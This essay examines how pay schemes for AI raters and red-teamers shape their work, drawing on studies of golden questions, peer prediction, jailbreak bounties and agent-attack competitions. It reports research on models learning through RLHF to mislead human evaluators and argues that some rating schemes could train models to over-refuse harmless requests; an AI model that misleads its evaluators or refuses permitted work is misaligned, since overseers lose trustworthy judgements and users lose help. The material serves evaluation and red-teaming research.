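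The second version of the test was also confusing. The general instruction was to choose the safer answer, but in the version the researchers print, one golden question told raters to choose an answer explaining how to make an ex-partner feel bad on social media. A rater who followed the general instruction might have failed.

Someone who clicks at random has a 25% chance of passing two golden questions. With ten, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,000, but a rater who is right 95% of the time would miss the bonus 40% of the time. Raters may also work only hard enough to pass. In the theoretical model of Liu, Wang and colleagues, this makes extra test questions less useful when the bonus is all or nothing. The developer's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of questions checked. If pay rises in step with the average score,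 the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Going from 100 checked questions to 400 would cut the loss by a little more than half under the first scheme and by three-quarters under the second.

Golden questions also need clear-cut answers, so they test the easiest part of the job. Liu, Cai and colleagues chose theirs from pairs for which an existing reward model predicted the better answer with near certainty. If those predictions are wrong on some subject, the developer will pay people to repeat the model's errors, unless a human expert checks the questions first. The developer should also include some harmless answers on alarming subjects, because a test in which every alarming-looking answer is harmful would reward raters who flag anything alarming.

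### Evaluators who tried hard and were still misled

Paying raters for accuracy does not guarantee that they will be accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF. Readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, and earned $3 if right and $1.50 if wrong. Programmers had ten minutes per program and earned $1 to $9, depending on whether they were right and how confident they said they were.

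| Task and type of reward model | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Laziness probably doesn't explain the increases. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. As with the students in Nairobi, money could make people try harder without making them able to spot the error. Wen and colleagues did not vary the pay, so their experiment doesn't show whether a larger bonus would have helped.

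The programmers' pay also rewarded overconfidence. Someone who thought she had a 50% chance of being right would earn $5 on average by claiming to be certain, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering "50%". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people from answering "50%", and they warn readers not to treat the confidence ratings as true probabilities. Even so, the programmers gave a 75% rating to most of the additional wrong programs they accepted after RLHF, so they weren't simply maximising their pay.

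Later work cast doubt on the training half of the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passages, so it could reward only answers that sounded convincing. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the three settings and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

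They did not repeat the human evaluations, so the original results are poor evidence of how much normal training teaches models to mislead people. Those results still show that experienced people, paid for accuracy and working under a time limit, accepted between 30% and 70% of the wrong outputs they saw.

### When flagging is the safest choice

Suppose a rater passes or flags each answer. She earns 5 cents for passing a harmless answer, loses a $2 balance for passing a harmful one and gets nothing for flagging. By the same break-even calculation as for the reset bonus, flagging is better for her on average than passing when the chance of harm exceeds 5/205, or 2.4%. If she instead gained 5 cents for each correct judgement and lost 5 cents for each wrong one, flagging would be better only above 50%.

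She might next rate 100 answers about medicine doses, each of which she thinks has a 10% chance of being harmful. If she is right about the odds and can't tell the answers apart, the first scheme gives her a reason to flag all 100, including about 90 harmless ones, while the second gives her a reason to pass all 100, including about 10 harmful ones.

Training on ratings from the first scheme could teach a model to refuse too much. Raters would give answers about doses low scores. They would pass most refusals and collect their 5 cents, since a refusal rarely contains anything harmful, so refusals would score higher than most of the useful answers. This is an inference from the payment rule, not an experimental result. Raters may not weigh the payments this carefully, and a developer could offset the effect by also collecting helpfulness ratings.

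The 2.4% threshold suits a developer who thinks that passing a harmful answer is 40 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. That ratio may be reasonable for instructions on making a weapon, but it is hard to justify for rude jokes.

The threshold would also move, as it does under the reset bonus, if the rater had to build up her balance 5 cents at a time. Two raters with the same opinion of an answer could then give it opposite labels because one had recently lost her bonus, and the developer would see this as a disagreement about the answer.

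A developer could avoid this by asking raters how likely and how serious the harm is, and paying them the same whatever they answer. He can then choose the threshold himself, and change it later without collecting new ratings. He would still need another way to check that the raters were attentive.

### Bonuses for agreement

Many ratings have no known right answer. For example, people can reasonably disagree about whether a joke is offensive. Without an answer key, a developer could pay raters for matching one another, but this rewards them for guessing what the majority will say.

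Suppose a rater finds a joke offensive but expects 70% of the others to pass it. She gains 5 cents if her rating matches that of another rater chosen at random and loses 5 cents if it doesn't. On average, she would lose 2 cents by flagging the joke and earn 2 cents by passing it. If everyone reasons this way, all the raters will pass a joke that 30% of them found offensive. Pay for "accuracy" has the same effect if the developer treats the majority view as correct.

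Paying raters for agreement can also punish them for unclear instructions. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, pairs of annotators agreed on 437 of 595 questions (73%) about how AI agents had tried to influence each other. The researchers then read 48 cases where annotators disagreed with an AI scorer. For three persuasion techniques, the annotators tended to follow the definitions, while the scorer tended to follow the examples in its instructions, which were broader. Penalizing disagreement with the scorer would have punished people who had read the definitions properly.

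Some texts are also harder to judge. In an experiment with 165 crowd workers, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found more disagreement on ambiguous texts. Raters paid for agreement would earn less for these texts through no fault of their own, and might avoid such texts if they could choose their tasks.

Economists have designed payments, known as peer prediction, that reward honest answers without an answer key. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses one such method, Bayesian truth serum, as a possible way to collect human feedback. Raters give their own opinion and predict what others will say, and they are paid more when their opinion turns out to be more common than people predicted. A rater with a minority view often thinks it is more common than other raters do, so she has reason to report it.

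The standard proof that peer prediction rewards honesty assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers will be distributed. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic and offers a proof that works without it if the pool of participants is large and varied. Many of these payments also make honesty the best strategy only on average. If raters need a minimum score to get a bonus, someone just below that score may do better by gambling on dishonest answers. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and Xu, 2025) proposes a rule for questions with two possible answers that makes an honest rater at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given score.

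These guarantees hold only for people who understand the rule and trust it. *Venire* (2024), a study of how online communities review posts, used a simpler arrangement. Raters judged whether a comment broke a community rule, then earned 10 cents if they correctly predicted whether six other people would largely agree with each other. The bonus depended only on the prediction, so raters had no financial reason to change their own judgement or to think harder about it.

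### Raters who use AI to do the work

A rater who is paid per task can finish faster by asking a chatbot which answer is better, in which case the developer gets another model's opinion instead of the human one it paid for.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written responses from crowd workers. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed AI-generated text, usually because of its style or because the worker had finished suspiciously fast. AI use is even harder to spot when workers only choose between A and B, because there is no prose style to examine.

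Some bonuses would make the problem worse. Raters who consult the same chatbot will agree with each other and collect an agreement bonus, and a chatbot can probably answer most clear-cut golden questions. Penalties might also make AI help more attractive. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026) describes a registered experiment to test whether people will pay more for access to AI when errors cost them more.

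A larger registered trial tests several remedies together. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, plan to recruit about 3,000 people from Prolific, plus comparison groups from other platforms. Participants will do a range of paid tasks, including data labelling. The researchers vary four things:

- base pay, which is high or low
- the bonus, which is zero, low or high
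- technical tools to prevent AI use, which are present or absent
- sanctions for AI use, which are either absent or combine a moral appeal with a fine

This makes 24 combinations. People see the base pay before they sign up, so it can affect who takes part. The researchers assign the bonus to individuals afterwards, so it can affect only what participants do. The moral appeal and the fine always come together, so the trial can't separate their effects. To detect AI use, the researchers will combine keystrokes, mouse movements, switching between browser tabs, text analysis and participants' own reports. The trial is due to run until the end of December 2026, and Kuruvila and colleagues have not yet reported results.

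Developers give many raters a model's suggestion to check, and here too an accuracy bonus can give raters less reason to check as the suggestions improve. If the suggestion is right 70% of the time and careful checking raises this to 85%, a rater who values the effort at 1 cent needs a bonus of about 7 cents per correct answer. If the suggestion is right 95% of the time and checking raises this to 98%, she needs about 33 cents. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) addresses this problem, but its experiments simulate the labellers instead of paying real ones. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), performance-based pay did not improve the accuracy of people who checked AI-generated entries in tables of emissions data. Requiring them to correct the errors they found raised accuracy from 66% to 68%.

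### Rejected work and threatened losses

Refusing to pay for bad work rewards raters for producing whatever the checker considers good. It also affects who bears the cost of careless raters. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), the researchers had to discard the answers of 23 of 41 crowd workers but paid all 41, so the cost of 100 usable labels rose from $40.98 to $93.33. Rejecting the work would have saved that money, but any honest worker among the 23 would have gone unpaid.

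Rejection also lowers a worker's approval rating, which they need for future jobs. Inter-Agent Influence required a rating of at least 99%, and a worker with two rejections needs 198 approved jobs to reach that.

Some researchers reject work or withhold payment when they suspect AI use, although no method of detecting it is reliable. Velutharambath and colleagues report that, of the 44 survey respondents who had noticed AI-generated text, 39% rejected submissions and 16% withheld payment. If a third of workers use AI, and a check catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others, one in five of the workers it flags will not have used AI.

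A large penalty for each error makes pay depend heavily on luck. Suppose a rater on the $2 scheme judges 200 answers, of which ten are harmful, and has a 90% chance of catching each harmful one. She earns $9.50 by passing the harmless ones. If she has $2 at risk on each harmful answer, she has a 35% chance of losing nothing, a 39% chance of losing $2 and a 26% chance of losing $4 or more. Equally skilled raters could therefore earn very different amounts for the same work.

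Such losses matter more to people who depend on the income. In a survey of American data workers by the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, only 23% had health insurance from their employer. Workers in that position may flag everything doubtful to protect their pay, or leave for safer work.

Threatening raters with losses may not improve their ratings anyway. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that adding an 80-cent deduction for errors to a 50-cent reward for correct answers tended to make people worse at judging when to follow AI advice. They also guaranteed everyone $20 an hour. Base pay was $6 for about half an hour, so a worker who knew about the guarantee could expect at least $10, and the first $4 of her bonuses made no difference to her total pay. A guaranteed wage protects people from large losses, but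 it also weakens the threat of deductions.

A developer can avoid this conflict by paying raters a decent hourly wage plus a modest bonus for answering golden questions correctly, with no deductions. If both wrongly flagged answers and missed harm reduce the bonus, raters can't earn it by flagging everything. The developer could also let raters mark an answer as uncertain and challenge a golden question they think is wrong, since they will sometimes be right.

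## What does this mean for paying people who test AI systems for failures?

Developers pay two kinds of people to test AI systems. Some stand in for ordinary users, like the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts, and the developer wants to know whether they heed warnings as often as users would. Others do red-teaming, which means they stand in for attackers and try to make a system fail or cause harm so that the developer can fix the fault. Red-teamers are useful only if they try about as hard and as long as someone with a real motive, and go after the same things.

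### Opposite incentives

Testers playing users should lose money when they let through a harmful action proposed by an AI assistant, while testers playing attackers should earn money when they make one happen, so the two groups need different payment schemes. If a developer paid testers playing users $2 for every dangerous command they spotted, they would search each line for one and catch far more than real users do. If testers playing attackers received a flat fee and were asked to behave naturally, many would stop after a few failed attempts.

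The developer also needs different people for the two jobs. Someone who has spent a week trying to trick an assistant knows what its failures look like, so she will no longer react to its warnings like an ordinary user.

### What each scheme rewards

The table compares five ways of paying stand-in attackers. It is based on the payment rules and assumes that testers mainly want money.

| Scheme | Effort | Variety | Duplicate findings | Near misses |
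|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | Little reason to persist after a setback | Testers can afford to try unusual ideas | Cost testers nothing | Testers lose nothing by reporting them |
| Fee per failure | Goes into quick, easy failures | Low, because a method that works is worth repeating | Common unless the rules exclude them | Earn nothing |
| Reward scaled to severity | Goes into the most serious failures | Low outside the best-paid categories | Depends on the rules | Can earn a smaller reward |
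| Prize for the first success | High among people who think they can win, until someone does | Rivals may try different ideas, but nobody needs a second method | Earn nothing | Testers may keep them secret |
| Open competition with several prizes | High near the top of the rankings | Depends on what the prizes reward | Common if the number of successes counts | Usually earn nothing |

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models from 324 crowd workers. Most workers were paid by the amount of work they did, at $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, while a few received $20 an hour. About 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each. Some workers reused a template and changed only a word or two, which Ganguli's team attributed to the incentive to finish more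 tasks per hour.

The main results held up when the researchers adjusted for the most prolific workers. But Anthropic's own staff found kinds of attack that did not appear in the data, and no worker tested the models' ability to write harmful code. The project doesn't show how much pay contributed to these gaps, since the instructions were also open-ended and the workers were not specialists.

Paying testers for each failure would have caused arguments about what counted as a failure. When three reviewers read a sample of the conversations, their agreement with each other and with the original tester was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The testers also rated their own success, so a fee per failure would have given them a reason to exaggerate.

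### An open competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long public competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents based on 22 models. An automated judge made the first decision on each submission, and human experts heard appeals. Participants shared $171,800 in prizes, which rewarded total successes, speed and being the first to make a model fail. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded.

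The organisers therefore paid less than $3 per success, or about $86 per participant. Few employers could buy so much effort at that price. However, prizes for quantity also encourage people to reuse a method that works. The researchers later built a test set from the submissions, keeping at most five attacks for each combination of model and target, or 4,700 in total. Because of that limit, we can't tell from the size of the test set how many of the other successes were repeats.

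Duplicate reports can still help a developer estimate how many faults remain undiscovered. Suppose two testers work separately, each finds 10 faults, and 5 of the faults are the same. Each tester found half of the faults the other found, which suggests that there are about 20 in all. Together they have found 15, so about 5 remain. This is probably an underestimate, because both testers will tend to find the easy faults. The developer can't make this estimate if testers don't report faults they think someone else has already found.

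### Bounties and near misses

Several developers offer large rewards for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer every question in a set its safeguards should block. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions using several methods. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same prizes and allowed for smaller awards for partial success. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize and the smaller awards but dropped the $10,000 prize. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the top reward to $50,000 and made the bounty an ongoing private programme, with smaller awards still at its discretion.

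A higher top reward can discourage people from reporting near misses. Suppose a tester has a method that works on three of five questions and thinks she has a 10% chance of extending it to all five. If she reports it now, the developer may fix the weakness and end her chance of the full reward. Keeping it secret is worth $2,500 to her on average when the reward is $25,000, and $5,000 when it is $50,000. The award for partial success has to exceed that amount to make reporting worthwhile, and she doesn't know how large it will be. A developer could help by publishing the size of that award and letting testers who report early keep their claim to the rest of the full reward.

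Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) comes closer to scaling rewards by severity. It pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. A second person can therefore earn a reward with a different method, but the scale does not clearly cover methods that work on only some of the questions.

Intermittent failures create a similar problem. Anthropic's bounty for ordinary security flaws pays nothing for reports that are not detailed enough to reproduce. If a developer applied a strict version of that rule to AI outputs, a failure that occurs in 1 of 20 attempts would often go unpaid, because someone who tried to reproduce it three times would have an 86% chance of never seeing it.

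### Two searches for the same kind of failure

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two attempts to find universal jailbreaks. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype safeguard, for a reward of up to $15,000. None of them got detailed answers to all ten questions with one method. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the goal required one method to work on all ten, since a method that worked on only some of them would still have revealed a worrying gap.

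Anthropic then put an updated safeguard online for a week, with eight questions. After two days, it offered $10,000 to the first person to clear all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody cleared them in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. It paid $55,000 in total, including extra prizes for two participants who had not qualified for the announced ones.

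The timing suggests that the prizes helped, but participants had also spent several days learning, and there was no comparison group without prizes. Anthropic decided on the extra payments after the week was over, so they can't have motivated anyone during it, but they may encourage people to enter the next competition.

### What a tester can expect to earn

Suppose a tester has a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in 40 hours of work. If the reward is $25,000 and she has no rivals, her expected pay is $2,500, or $62.50 an hour. If only the first person to succeed is paid, her expected pay falls as more people take part. The table is calculated for testers who have the same skill and work equally long.

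| Number of testers | Each tester's chance of winning | Expected pay per hour, $25,000 prize | Expected pay per hour, $50,000 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $62.50 | $125 |
| 10 | 6.5% | $41 | $81 |
| 50 | 2.0% | $12 | $25 |
| 100 | 1.0% | $6 | $13 |

Mercor's *STEM Uplift Trials ($40/h)*, a recruitment notice for a study of AI assistance, offers science graduates a guaranteed $40 an hour. With ten testers, the $25,000 prize is worth about the same on average, but each tester has a 93% chance of going unpaid. With 50 testers, even the doubled prize is worth less on average. Experienced security researchers can probably earn more than $40 an hour elsewhere, so the people with the best chance of winning may be the hardest to attract.

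Anthropic's week-long search paid about $15 an hour on average, if we count only the 3,700 hours spent by the 339 people who answered at least one question. The average for everyone who tried was no more than $5.50 an hour.

People were already attacking the system before Anthropic announced any prizes, so money is not the only motive. Some may have wanted recognition or enjoyed the puzzle. A larger prize might therefore do more to attract skilled people than to make those already taking part try harder. As with the students in Nairobi, extra effort may not produce better results.

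### When nobody succeeds

If every hour of work has the same chance of producing a success, zero successes in 3,000 hours is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a rate of up to one success per 1,000 hours. At that rate, an attacker who worked full time for a year, or about 2,000 hours, would have an 86% chance of succeeding.

However, total hours don't show how long each person spent testing. The 183 people in the private search averaged about 16 hours each, or two hours a week. If a successful attack takes 200 hours of experience with the system, many short efforts will reveal little about what one long effort could achieve. Developers should therefore report how the hours were spread across people, as well as the total. Testers' skills also matter. Anthropic (2025) made a later bounty invite-only to give participants timely feedback, which may keep good testers working but also excludes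 people the company doesn't think to invite.

The results also don't show that the prototype was harder to defeat than the updated system. The week-long search produced one clearly universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, 3,000 hours of searching would produce none 44% of the time. The prototype also refused so many harmless requests that Anthropic thought it might not be practical to use.

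Testers can also have advantages over real attackers. Participants in the week-long search learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal might have to try out the instructions. Anthropic left the safeguard unchanged all week. In ordinary use, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered the safeguard and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

A real attacker has a reason to avoid detection, but a tester with permission can make thousands of clumsy attempts. A developer could simulate the risk of detection by giving each tester an opening balance and deducting money whenever the monitoring system flags an attempt. This would make testers more selective, but they would also find fewer faults, so the deductions would be better applied to a separate group of testers.

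A developer could judge how thorough a search was by secretly planting some known weaknesses and counting how many the testers find. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a serious real weakness exists, and the testers don't find one. That chance falls to about 17% if they found 80% of the planted weaknesses, but only to about 44% if they found 20%. This assumes that the planted weaknesses are as hard to find as real ones, which is difficult to ensure.

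### Motivation in a biology trial

Some studies use paid participants to estimate whether AI could help people misuse biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 beginners eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks like those needed to make a virus, using harmless materials. About half could use AI models as well as the internet. The three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of participants with AI and 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

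Participants received hourly pay and a bonus "upon completion of the protocol". The bonus was probably for staying until the end, since only nine people completed the core tasks. Mercor's *Chemistry Specialist* (2025), a job advertisement that appears to be for this trial, offered $333.33 per 20-hour week and a $1,000 completion bonus. The advertised start date was more than three weeks before the trial began, so the final terms may have differed. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, but a bonus for attendance gives people little reason to repeat a failed experiment.

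In the main text and methods, Hong and colleagues do not discuss whether participants were as motivated as someone with a harmful aim. They attribute the low success rates mainly to the difficulty of the tasks and suggest that participants may not have known how to use the AI most effectively. The two groups reported similar effort, so a difference in effort probably doesn't explain the result, but both groups could have tried less hard than a real attacker would.

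The trial also barred participants from studying the tasks outside sessions or asking other people for help, but neither rule would stop a determined person. However, it gave participants a fully equipped laboratory. In a post published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials over- or underestimate AI's real-world effects. The post discusses participants' skill with AI but not their motivation.

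Greater motivation could reduce the measured benefit of AI if participants without it found good instructions for themselves, or increase the benefit if participants with AI caught more of its mistakes. Researchers could test this by offering a randomly chosen half of each group a bonus for success. The *Molecular Biology Technician* job advertisement, for similar independent laboratory work, offered a $1,000 bonus for completing the tasks. *Research Protocol Technician* (2026), an advertisement for a new eight-week study by Active Site, the nonprofit behind the trial, offers $26.25 an hour and a bonus of $230 to $2,400, but doesn't specify what determines the amount. The maximum bonus would add 57% to a participant's wages.

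### Pay for disturbing content

Red-teamers may spend hours trying to produce threats, abuse or instructions for violence. Ganguli's team warned workers about this and encouraged them to choose topics within their own tolerance. Reviewers in a follow-up task could preview a conversation and skip it if it looked too upsetting, and they had a group chat with each other and the researchers.

Reviewers who answered a survey generally reported little negative emotion and found the work engaging. But the survey was optional and came only after ten tasks, so anyone who found the material upsetting might have left before then.

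Pay can undermine these protections. A tester who is paid only when she elicits a harmful output may lose income if she avoids a topic that distresses her. If the reward rises with severity, the most disturbing material can be the most profitable. In a competition for one prize, most testers do the same work unpaid.

Paying by the hour lets testers take breaks or change topics without losing money. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowd workers on a dataset that included red-team prompts earned an estimated average of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, about twice the local average or more. The workers had eight-hour days, free weekends and regular in-person meetings to reduce stress. A developer who also wants to reward results could add a bonus for well-documented reports on any topic the tester chose, including near misses.

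Confidentiality rules can make support harder to find. Participants in Anthropic's current bounty need permission to disclose their findings or the test questions, so they may hesitate to talk to friends about what they have read. A developer could offer them a counsellor covered by the same agreement.
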